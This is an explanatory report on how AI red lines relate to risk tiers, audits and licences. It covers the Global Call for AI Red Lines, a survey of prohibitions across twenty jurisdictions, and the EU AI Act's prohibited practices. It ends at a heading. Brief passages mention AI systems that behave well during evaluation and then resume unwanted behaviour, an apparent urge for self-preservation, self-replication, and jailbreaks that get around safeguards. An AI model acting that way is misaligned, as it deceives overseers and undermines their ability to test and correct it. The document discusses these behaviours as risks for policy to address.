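# How AI red lines share the work with risk tiers, audits and licences

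## The four instruments and what each can do

Governments limit artificial intelligence (AI) with four main legal instruments. A prohibition forbids a particular use or behaviour of an AI system, and people in the field call it a red line when lawmakers consider that use or behaviour too dangerous or wrong to permit. A risk tier is a legal class of AI systems with its own duties, which grow with the risk lawmakers think the class poses. An audit is an examination of a system or a company against stated criteria. A licence is permission a company or person must obtain from an authority before developing, releasing or using a system.

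AI law usually distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to hire staff, the software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer.

| Instrument | What triggers it | When it acts | Who has to prove what |
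|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Someone puts a system to a forbidden use, or a system shows a forbidden behaviour | Mostly after the breach; before release where engineers can test for the behaviour | Usually the authority proves the breach |
| Risk tier | A system fits the legal description of a class | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | The provider shows that the system meets the requirements of its class |
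| Audit | A date or event that a law or a contract specifies | Before or after release | The company opens its records and the auditor reaches a finding |
| Licence | Someone wants to carry out the licensed activity | Before the activity starts | The applicant satisfies the authority |

### Rules before release and penalties after harm

A lawmaker can set conditions for release before anything goes wrong, or rely afterwards on fines, criminal penalties and claims for damages. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that decide which approach works better: how much the authority knows about the risk compared with private parties, whether those parties could pay for all the harm they do, whether anyone would sue them, and what each approach costs to run.

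For AI, some of these factors favour penalties after harm and others count against them. Developers generally know their own systems better than a regulator does, which favours penalties. But a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was the reason and so may not sue, and no company could pay for a pandemic that its model helped someone to cause. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally better for society than relying on either alone. That is a theoretical result about accident risks in general, and the right mix for AI remains an open question.

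### Prohibitions

A use red line forbids people or organisations from doing something with an AI system, such as mass surveillance in public spaces. Under that ban, a camera network may still be able to follow one face through a city, but nobody may deploy it for that purpose. A behaviour red line forbids the AI system itself from doing something, or from being able to do it, whoever gave the order. The usual example is self-replication, in which a system copies itself without human approval.

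A law can restrict how people use AI or how AI systems behave, and this choice largely determines when authorities can apply it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council, treats use red lines like other limits on human conduct, with penalties after a violation. Behaviour red lines are closer to safety rules for machines and can include design requirements before release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Engineers can test for a capability before release, whereas an authority can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has misused the system. Of the 127 prohibitions the paper covers, all from outside the United States and China, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome.

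For a behaviour red line to work before release, someone must be able to tell whether a system crosses it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes marking one boundary where the behaviour is clearly acceptable and another where it clearly is not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Once the line is precise enough, the developer must show that the system will stay on the right side of it, or redesign it. The essay concedes that developers probably cannot show this for many systems that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A strict behaviour red line, taken literally, would therefore keep much of current AI off the market. The essay accepts this and argues that developers should switch to designs whose safety they can verify.

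"The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it, one AI researcher told the interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The danger was a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement. A regulator can easily check a benchmark score, but a model may pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with that process. Another interviewee, who used to work at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The gap between the test and the danger is probably smaller for self-replication, an act that engineers can observe, than for something like "power-seeking".

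Prohibitions can also be absolute or conditional. An absolute prohibition has no exceptions, while a conditional one applies only under stated conditions or where no exception fits. For example, the EU bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, as Fry (2025) notes in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. An official or a court has to interpret a conditional ban, for instance by deciding whether a stress monitor for crane operators counts as a safety measure.

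Lawmakers have done less to support the enforcement of absolute bans than of conditional ones, even though absolute bans sound stronger. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions in the collection by Schwab and colleagues, 27 specify no way of detecting a breach. Many absolute bans are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, where enforcement relies on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation, while conditional bans tend to be in regulatory regimes that already have a supervisor. Across all 127 prohibitions, 56 percent don't specify who would detect a breach, and more than half of the rest rely on the regulated party to monitor itself. These figures describe only the legal texts, and police may well catch breaches that no text assigns to anyone.

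A narrow ban doesn't affect most lawful users, but it stops anyone who had a good reason to do the forbidden thing, because an absolute ban makes no exception for people who would do it carefully.

### Risk tiers

A tiered law allows most AI systems to be sold, and a system's class determines how much work its provider must do first. Under the EU AI Act and similar laws, companies may sell and use a high-risk system only if it meets listed requirements. Before sale, the provider or an outside body checks the system against those requirements, which the Act calls conformity assessment. The provider then registers the system in an EU database and signs a declaration of conformity. After release, authorities monitor the market, and a system that changes substantially must be assessed again.

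All of this requires a classifier, meaning a rule or a person that sorts systems into classes. Fry, drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, lists five jobs for a risk-based regulator: define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, put it in a category, and tie the category to institutions and resources. Fry doubts that regulators can assess the risk of every AI system. For some, nobody can calculate how likely or how large the harm would be, so the sorting rests on a judgement about whose interests matter most. A poor judgement puts heavy duties on harmless programs and none on dangerous ones.

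Providers that follow the law have to document, test and monitor their systems. How much work this takes depends on whether technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment are in place. When the EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, legislators acknowledged in the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that both had come late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies faced the prospect of having to meet requirements without an agreed way to show that they had.

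### Audits

An audit produces a finding but does not forbid or permit anything. The finding is useful only if the auditor had a clear criterion, enough access and no reason to please the company.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its system; in a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier; and in a third-party audit, the examiner is an outsider who is supposed to be independent. Research reviewed in the paper suggests that independence requires more than separating the auditor from the company being audited. Auditors are more accurate when the company neither chooses nor pays them and cannot buy other services from them. In randomised trials, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when their fees came from government funding rather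 than from the polluting firm.

The criterion is at least as hard to get right. An instruction to check that a system "does not discriminate" will mean different things to different auditors, while a single numerical measure of fairness can miss other kinds of bias. For comparison, when pairs of health inspectors saw identical conditions, they disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Auditors also have trouble with access, since companies can invoke trade secrets, insist on non-disclosure agreements or demand to review the audit before publication.

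Someone must also be able to act on the result of an evaluation. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a public body that evaluates AI, but only one of those bodies, the EU's AI Office, has the power to act on what it finds. The others can establish that a model is dangerous but cannot make its developer change it.

Each audit requires a company to pay fees, commit staff time and expose internal records. If every minor update required a new audit, companies might delay updates that would make their systems safer.

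### Licences

A licence authorises something that the law otherwise forbids. Every licensing scheme therefore includes a prohibition, which the authority can lift for an applicant who passes the test. The applicant has the burden of proof, so the activity stays illegal if the authority remains in doubt.

A licensing scheme can be no better than its test. Guha and colleagues compare AI with cars, where crash tests work because they imitate real crashes. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, and its developer may not know all its uses when training ends, so it is hard to know what a test should imitate. Narrow systems are easier to test. The US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medical devices, had approved 950 devices that use AI by August 2024. Updates to these devices are still awkward to regulate, because the agency must decide which changes are large enough to need a new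 approval. It has begun to explore plans under which one approval covers a limited set of later changes.

Licensing usually burdens lawful users more than any other instrument short of an outright ban. Applicants have to wait, and the delay and paperwork are harder on small firms than on large ones. In 2018 the median review of a standard drug application in the United States took 10.1 months. By one estimate the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.1 billion, but that includes all research and development, so it overstates the cost of licensing alone. Guha and colleagues warn that a licence with heavy enough requirements works as a partial ban. The authority also has to find people who never applied, which is difficult when they can train or run a model in another country.

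### One hiring program under each instrument

The choice of instrument makes a large difference to the supermarket chain that uses a program to rank job applicants. If a legislature banned such ranking, the chain would break the law the first time it ran the program, however fair the results. The software company would lose its market. Enforcement would depend on someone finding out that the chain used the program, which applicants can't tell from a rejection.

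In the EU, the program falls under a risk tier. The European Commission gives the example of a public employment agency whose system ranks candidates for vacancies. It classes the system as high-risk and rules out the exceptions, because the rankings directly affect which candidates the agency refers to employers. The supermarket chain cannot avoid this classification just by having a manager make the final decision. In *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the Commission's draft guidelines as meaning that human involvement does not by itself change a system's class. The provider may sell the program if it meets the requirements and passes the conformity assessment. These duties apply to listed uses of this kind from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

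Under an audit law, such as New York City's law on AI in hiring, the chain may use the program once an independent auditor has examined it for bias. The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the program selects people from different groups. If it shortlists 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. The audit law attaches no consequence to that number, so the chain may keep using the program unless some other rule, for example in discrimination law, prevents it.

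Finally, suppose a legislature required a licence. The program would be illegal until an authority approved it, and the authority would have to decide beforehand what ratio is good enough and which applicants to test it on. It would also have to decide whether retraining the program on this year's applications requires a new licence. The supermarket chain would get more assurance than an audit provides, but it would have to fill its vacancies without the program until the licence was granted.

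### Alternatives, and means of enforcement

Lawmakers sometimes choose an instrument based on the type of harm. The case for banning mass surveillance is that its purpose is harmful, so better accuracy makes the camera network more oppressive and no test result would make it acceptable. Much of the harm from the hiring program comes from error and bias that a provider can measure and reduce, so requirements and audits can help.

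In other cases the instruments work together, and an authority enforces a red line through an audit or a licence. For example, lawmakers could back a ban on self-replication by requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model. The authority would grant the licence only after an outside auditor had tested whether the model can copy itself and the authority had accepted the developer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. The World Economic Forum piece lists registration, licensing and certification among the ways to secure compliance before deployment. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement on prohibitions, also asks for independent testing before deployment.

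None of the 127 prohibitions in national law that Schwab and colleagues collected specifies a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which the ban takes effect. An auditor checking a model against one of them before release would first have to decide what level of ability is too high.

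## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and what it leaves to other rules

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, a group of scientists, former politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on international prohibitions for AI. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, called the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). By July 2026, over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people had signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They urge governments to agree on the red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

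The idea of AI red lines predates the Global Call. In 2024, leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere issued the IDAIS-Beijing statement through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers. The statement called for several red lines, including one against AI systems that replicate or evolve without human oversight.

The organisers of the Global Call endorse no particular list and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but they offer ten examples. Six are use red lines. They would forbid people to:

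- hand nuclear launch decisions to AI
- kill with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control
- run mass surveillance or social scoring, which rates citizens on their behaviour
- deploy AI that hides from users that it isn't human
- use AI to produce sexual abuse material of children or to manipulate them
- manipulate whole populations with AI that persuades better than human experts

The other four are behaviour red lines. They would prohibit cyberattack agents released without controls, systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that nobody can switch off immediately if humans lose control of them.

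Several of the organisers' examples of red lines are conditional, although they want red lines to hold "under any circumstances". One example allows a system to copy itself if a human authorises it. This would work much like a licence, except that the example leaves open who may give the authorisation. Read literally, an engineer at the company that built the system could give it. The ban on the "uncontrolled release" of cyberattack agents also implies that someone can approve a controlled release. That ban covers, among others, agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them, so an illegal agent could become legal once defenders caught up.

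### Enforcement by treaty, licence and audit

The organisers' enforcement plan relies heavily on licences and audits. States would first agree on the red lines in a binding treaty, so that companies could not escape them by moving to a country with weaker rules. Each government would then write the red lines into national law and set up regulators that license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would develop standard audit methods and check systems from any company or country.

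The comparison with nuclear inspection has limits. Inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, which is hard to make and hard to hide. An AI model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, and its abilities show only when someone tests for them.

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed such problems behind closed doors at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law held in London. Many feared that red lines would be purely symbolic unless someone could verify compliance, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. The group reached a strong consensus that evaluators independent of the industry should test models before release.

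One proposal was to license the auditors as well. A government would set the acceptable level of risk and license private organisations to verify that developers meet it. These organisations would set technical criteria, test models against them and award a seal of approval. A developer that failed could lose its own licence to operate. The weak point is that if developers could shop around for a seal, verifiers would have a reason to please them, as auditors do when companies choose and pay them.

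Two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, already test frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. Schwab and colleagues note that evaluators complain of inconsistent access and of getting days for the work instead of weeks. No law or guideline in the twenty jurisdictions they studied requires developers to give such testers access.

Discussions of red lines also tend to produce proposals that aren't prohibitions. For AI aimed at children, the Athens participants wanted rules as strict as those for medicines, with a child-rights impact assessment and an independent audit before release and monitoring afterwards. The Global Call's example on children's safety includes the same assessment and monitoring. Like the requirements of a risk tier, these duties apply to products that companies are allowed to sell.

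### Proof before release

Stuart Russell, who signed the call, and colleagues want developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, they argue that fines, damages and criminal penalties may deal with some harms but cannot deter AI behaviour that ends in a permanent loss of human control. They compare the duty to the rules for nuclear power. Before starting a reactor, an operator must show that it is extremely unlikely to fail, even if the operator doesn't yet know how to design one that safe. The required level of safety depends mainly on how much protection people need, whatever developers can currently achieve.

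Ordinary testing cannot provide this proof. Suppose a developer sends a model a million typical requests and it never gives advice on making a biological weapon. The developer can be 95 percent confident that the model fails on fewer than about three typical requests in a million. That estimate doesn't cover attackers, who search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and a single success may be enough. Russell and colleagues therefore want assurance that covers essentially all inputs, including hostile ones.

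They doubt that current language models could pass even if researchers understood them much better. Developers train these models to imitate human text, and imitating people well may include unsafe behaviour such as an apparent urge for self-preservation. A year later, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

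The nuclear comparison works best where engineers can define the failure. They know what a meltdown is and can estimate its probability partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Russell and colleagues suggest defining "power-seeking" by an AI system roughly as an action that substantially increases the system's ability to achieve goals in future. An assistant that installs a useful program for its owner might meet that definition. They also mention listing special cases to clarify the line, and a regulator would probably need such a list before it could demand proof that a system won't cross it.

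The Global Call for AI Red Lines says that red lines are "not a complete solution for all AI risks". It argues that an agreement on prohibitions would lay the groundwork for wider cooperation on standards, incident reporting and emergency planning.

### Harms without a red line

The Global Call opens by warning of dangers that include mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. Neither is among the six areas that the organisers say came up in all six of the campaign's workshops. Participants in one of those workshops, the Athens Roundtable, produced a list of seven.

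| Danger | In the call's main text | Common to all six workshops | Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Engineered pandemics | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Only under security concerns | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Only under security concerns | Yes | Yes, with military escalation |
| Mass manipulation | Yes, with disinformation | Yes | Yes, in one area with children's safety |
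| Children's safety | Manipulation of children | Yes | Yes, in one area with manipulation |
| AI in control of critical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |
| Human rights and justice | Systematic violations | No | Yes |
| Mass unemployment | Yes | No | No |

The organisers see the agreement on six areas as a sign of possible consensus on what is unacceptable. But the same campaign convened all the workshops, so this is weaker evidence than if six unconnected groups had reached the same list. It's also easier to agree on an area than on a rule, and the Athens participants did not fully agree even on the specific red lines in their own report.

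Mass unemployment is missing from the red lines, most likely because a prohibition has to forbid an act, and no single act causes mass unemployment. A firm that replaces ten clerks with software does something lawful, and the harm appears only when thousands of firms do the same. Audits and licences for AI systems wouldn't help much either, since a system that replaces clerks may be working as its developer promised. Governments worried about this harm will probably have to use tax, employment and welfare policy.

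The absence of human rights is harder to explain because lawmakers have already written many prohibitions in this area. The six workshop areas cover 43 percent of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected. The Athens areas cover 54 percent, mainly because they include human rights and justice. Eight of the prohibitions outside the six workshop areas come from the EU AI Act, including its ban on scraping facial images. Schwab and colleagues call these the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample.

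Politics may explain part of it. The organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and some of those states run extensive surveillance systems. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against mass surveillance and social scoring, but it isn't binding. The campaign still lists mass surveillance among its example red lines.

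Some of what the Athens participants wanted under this heading would not fit in a list of prohibitions. They asked that people be able to challenge AI-influenced decisions on matters such as welfare or asylum, which requires an appeals procedure and access to the reasons for a decision. Companies may invoke trade secrets to resist disclosing those reasons.

### What twenty jurisdictions already prohibit

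Treaty negotiators could start from prohibitions that already exist in national rules. To see how many there are, Schwab and four colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, between 8 June and 30 July 2026. None of the twenty hosts a company that trains frontier models. The team worked from the original texts and kept those that define general-purpose AI or respond to its particular risks. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

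The result was 101 laws and other documents with 382 relevant provisions, of which only 22 percent are binding law. The 382 provisions include the 127 prohibitions. Prohibitions on uses have the most force, because about half are binding and about half name some way to detect a breach. Of the prohibitions on capabilities, a fifth are binding and two fifths name a way to detect a breach. The international debate is mostly about dangerous capabilities, where national rules are weakest.

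By the paper's percentages, only about eight of the 127 prohibitions name someone other than the regulated party to monitor for breaches. Examples include a returning officer, who runs an election, in Singapore and a procuring ministry in Japan. All of these monitors existed for another purpose, and none is one of the new AI institutes.

Coverage is thinnest for the worst harms. The researchers found one prohibition on AI help with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capabilities. There are more on loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates, where the documents mostly use "should". The wording also varies widely:

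- Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people.
- New South Wales, in Australia, asks for limits on self-replication and for emergency off-switches.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances.

No two of these share a threshold, so a treaty negotiator could not simply copy the common part.

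Ordinary weapons law forbids people elsewhere from building a nerve agent with a chatbot's help, but the single entry on weapons doesn't reflect this because the researchers counted only rules that deal with AI. Several Athens participants proposed asking courts to apply the existing biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker.

The numbers have other limits. The researchers generally made one record per section of a document, so a count shows how much text a jurisdiction has on a subject but is a poor guide to how strict that text is. They left out defence and national security, including autonomous weapons. Nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well, so they used AI-assisted translation with further checks. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. One of the five researchers also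 works at The Future Society, and a finding that national rules have large gaps helps a campaign for an international agreement.

### The deadline

On 23 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussions, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He was speaking in Barbados at the end of a special summit on AI safety. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

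The organisers of the Global Call had hoped for faster progress. They suggested that states endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them more fully at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. Under their plan, either the General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations by the end of the year or a group of willing states would start them. Even on this schedule, treaty talks could have been only just starting at the end of 2026.

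Guterres suggested that countries begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments need common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which the public trusts because governments hold the makers to account. All three industries require strict approval before use.

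British Prime Minister Andy Burnham used language closer to the campaign's. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

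Human control is a goal that would become a red line only once someone specified which systems or acts violate it. The more concrete parts of both proposals concern testing, reporting and oversight. Guterres and Burnham have in effect adopted the campaign's ideas about enforcement before there is a list of prohibitions to enforce.

Britain also intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is risky because the campaign's plan depends on national regulators, and they will not be in place when a treaty arrives if every government waits for one. Schwab and colleagues argue that states can close gaps in their own rules before they agree on which capabilities to prohibit.

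### The case against global red lines

Some critics doubt that another year or two would make a difference. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. He advises countries without a leading developer to focus on how people deploy AI. The London think tank Chatham House adds that private firms hold the data on what models can do and that international institutions lack enforcement power. It expects meaningful global coordination to be feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

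Many participants in the Athens discussion on how to make red lines work shared these doubts. They expected governments to claim exemptions for national security. They also saw no natural place to draw a line against self-improvement, because developers already use AI to improve AI and the change is gradual. Participants broadly agreed that small steps were more practical than an ambitious treaty. They suggested putting red lines into procurement rules, financing conditions and sector-specific regulation, and writing model laws that countries could adapt.

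The organisers reply that rivals have reached such agreements before. States negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. The later Chemical Weapons Convention created a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The organisers also point out that the United States and China already agree that humans should control nuclear weapons, and that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in 2026. If the largest powers refuse to join, a coalition of smaller states could go ahead without them, as one did with the 1997 ban on landmines.

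The landmine precedent is the least convincing of these. A country that joins the mine ban gives up its own mines, so the treaty has some effect even if other countries stay out. A coalition on AI without the United States and China would include almost none of the companies it wanted to restrain. Its main leverage would be access to its markets, and the Athens participants expected companies to respond by threatening to withdraw their services.

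That lever's effect depends on whether companies would build a different model for each market. Schwab and colleagues report disagreement about this in the EU's case. Some think a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra documentation. Others think safety measures built into the model itself are too costly to vary by country, so companies will apply them everywhere. A ban on a capability is closer to the second case, which gives a coalition some hope of influencing models built elsewhere.

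The organisers argue against waiting for a crisis because the harms they care about most may be irreversible. They cite a 2024 forecast, reported by Google DeepMind, that gave 2027 as the median date for AI that can replicate and spread on the internet by itself. The small steps that the Athens participants preferred, such as procurement rules and sector laws, don't need the US or China to sign anything. But these rules apply to products that someone buys or uses, so they would not cover a dangerous system that an American or Chinese developer ran only on its own computers.

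## The EU AI Act: prohibited practices and high-risk systems in one law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines prohibitions and risk tiers in one statute. Article 5 bans certain practices, some with exceptions. Article 6 defines high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet the Act's requirements. Some other systems are subject only to transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, and the Act leaves the rest largely unregulated.

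The bans have applied since February 2025. Legislators have postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, a use of AI that falls just outside a ban is often not subject to the duties meant for it.

The Act doesn't cover AI that governments use exclusively for defence or national security, or systems that researchers build solely for science. A laboratory may therefore study how subliminal images influence people, even though it is illegal to sell a product that seriously harms people in this way.

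### The eight original prohibitions

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the bans in about 135 pages. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission wrote them to guide the national authorities that enforce it. Article 5 originally prohibited:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
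- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same likely result
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
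- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring race, religion, political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation from biometric data such as faces
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces for law enforcement, outside a few listed situations

Seven of the eight prohibitions apply to providers as well as deployers. The exception is the ban on live identification for law enforcement, which covers only the use, so companies may still sell the systems. Under the other seven, an authority could act before anyone uses a product, for example against a company that sells emotion-reading software to schools.

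A provider of general-purpose software that can infer emotions may not know whether a customer will use it on employees. The European Commission expects the provider to forbid this use in its terms and to act if it learns of misuse, but not to monitor all its customers.

The ban on manipulation also covers some behaviour that nobody intended. A system may learn to deceive people because deception improves its performance in training. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when someone is evaluating it, behaves well until the evaluation ends, then resumes the unwanted behaviour. Such deception may be illegal if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This comes close to a behaviour red line, although an authority would also have to show that the deception distorts people's decisions.

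### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two routes into the high-risk class. One is through product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under a law listed in Annex I to the Act and needs an outside assessment under that law. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans would usually qualify.

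The other way a system can qualify as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

A provider can take its own system out of Annex III if the system poses no significant risk of harm. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

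- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement.
- It only prepares for an assessment that someone else makes.

A program that does nothing but convert job applications into a standard format might pass. A program that profiles people never can.

No authority approves this decision beforehand, so much of the classifying is done by providers, who have the most to gain from a lower risk class. The provider writes down its reasons, registers the system in an EU database and gives the document to an authority that asks for it.

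Clear guidance would make it easier to challenge a provider's reasoning. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines, with a comprehensive list of examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and invited comments on a draft until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

### Emotion recognition

The ban on emotion recognition applies only if four conditions are all met: someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system; the system infers emotions; it does so in a workplace or an educational institution; and there is no medical or safety reason for it.

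Each condition needs interpretation, and the European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly to include intentions and attitudes, so an employer can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count, so companies may sell software that warns a pilot who is getting tired. Observing an expression doesn't count either. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but it may not use software to infer from the smiles that they are happy.

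The text of the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission reads the ban as limited to such data, for consistency with a definition elsewhere in the Act. The ban therefore covers software that infers anger from the way employees type, but not software that infers it from the words they type. Employees might reasonably find both equally intrusive.

The "workplace" includes job interviews, home offices and volunteer work. These examples follow the Commission's reading:

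| Use of emotion recognition | Result |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks anger in its employees' voices | Banned |
| The same call centre tracks anger in its customers' voices | High-risk |
| A university infers whether students are paying attention | Banned |
| Someone learns a language at home with an app that reads emotions | High-risk |
| A school requires its students to use that app | Banned |
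| An employer looks for signs of burnout | Banned |
| An employer provides a tool that helps an autistic employee | High-risk, under the medical exception |

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop can't justify scanning its staff as a way to prevent theft. An employer should also check whether something less intrusive would work. General stress monitoring is illegal, but the Commission allows monitoring where stress or poor concentration creates a specific risk, such as around dangerous machines. A stress monitor for crane operators would therefore probably be lawful if the employer didn't use the readings to judge performance.

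The guidelines also allow a call centre to use emotion recognition to train its employees if the results never reach the human resources department or affect anyone's job. The statute makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a court could reject this one.

Legislators banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools for two reasons. They doubted that the technology works, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they thought that employees and students are in a weak position to object. The doubts about reliability apply just as much to customers, so the imbalance of power must explain why the ban covers only workplaces and schools.

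### Social scoring and credit scoring

The ban on social scoring has a more complicated test. It covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads or could lead to worse treatment. That treatment must either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

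The European Commission gives the example of a city that rates its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from people with low scores, who may have returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. The penalty is far too severe for this behaviour, which has nothing to do with eligibility for benefits.

The ban also covers private companies. It can still apply when a person makes the final decision, if the score played a sufficiently important part. It can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it.

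Credit scoring fits much of this description. A lender collects data about people's behaviour over time, predicts whether they will repay and refuses those with low scores. This is legal, but in the high-risk tier, when the lender uses relevant financial information, such as income, expenses and debts, and follows consumer protection law. But if a credit agency decides on a housing loan using unrelated personal characteristics, the Commission considers that social scoring, so a change in the data used could make a high-risk program illegal.

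Lenders can use the EU's Consumer Credit Directive alongside the AI Act to work out what is "related". The directive requires credit assessments to rest on relevant and accurate information about the borrower's finances. It rules out data from social networks and sensitive personal data, including health and ethnic origin. A lender that obeys the directive has a good argument that the AI Act's ban doesn't apply to it.

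Other sectors may have no such law to rely on. A car insurer can raise a driver's premium because a device in the car shows that the driver speeds, if the increase is proportionate. A life insurer cannot set premiums using a customer's unrelated spending data from a bank. Officials will have to decide many cases between these two by judging how closely two parts of someone's life are connected.

Authorities can't enforce the ban on social scoring without examining how a system works. The Commission expects the provider and deployer to show which data the system uses, that it works as they intended and that any unfavourable treatment it leads to is justified. Enforcement therefore involves something very like an audit, with much of the burden of proof on the company. The ban on emotion recognition at work is easier to enforce, because an inspector mostly needs to know what the system infers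 and where it is used.

### Where the bans and the high-risk tier meet

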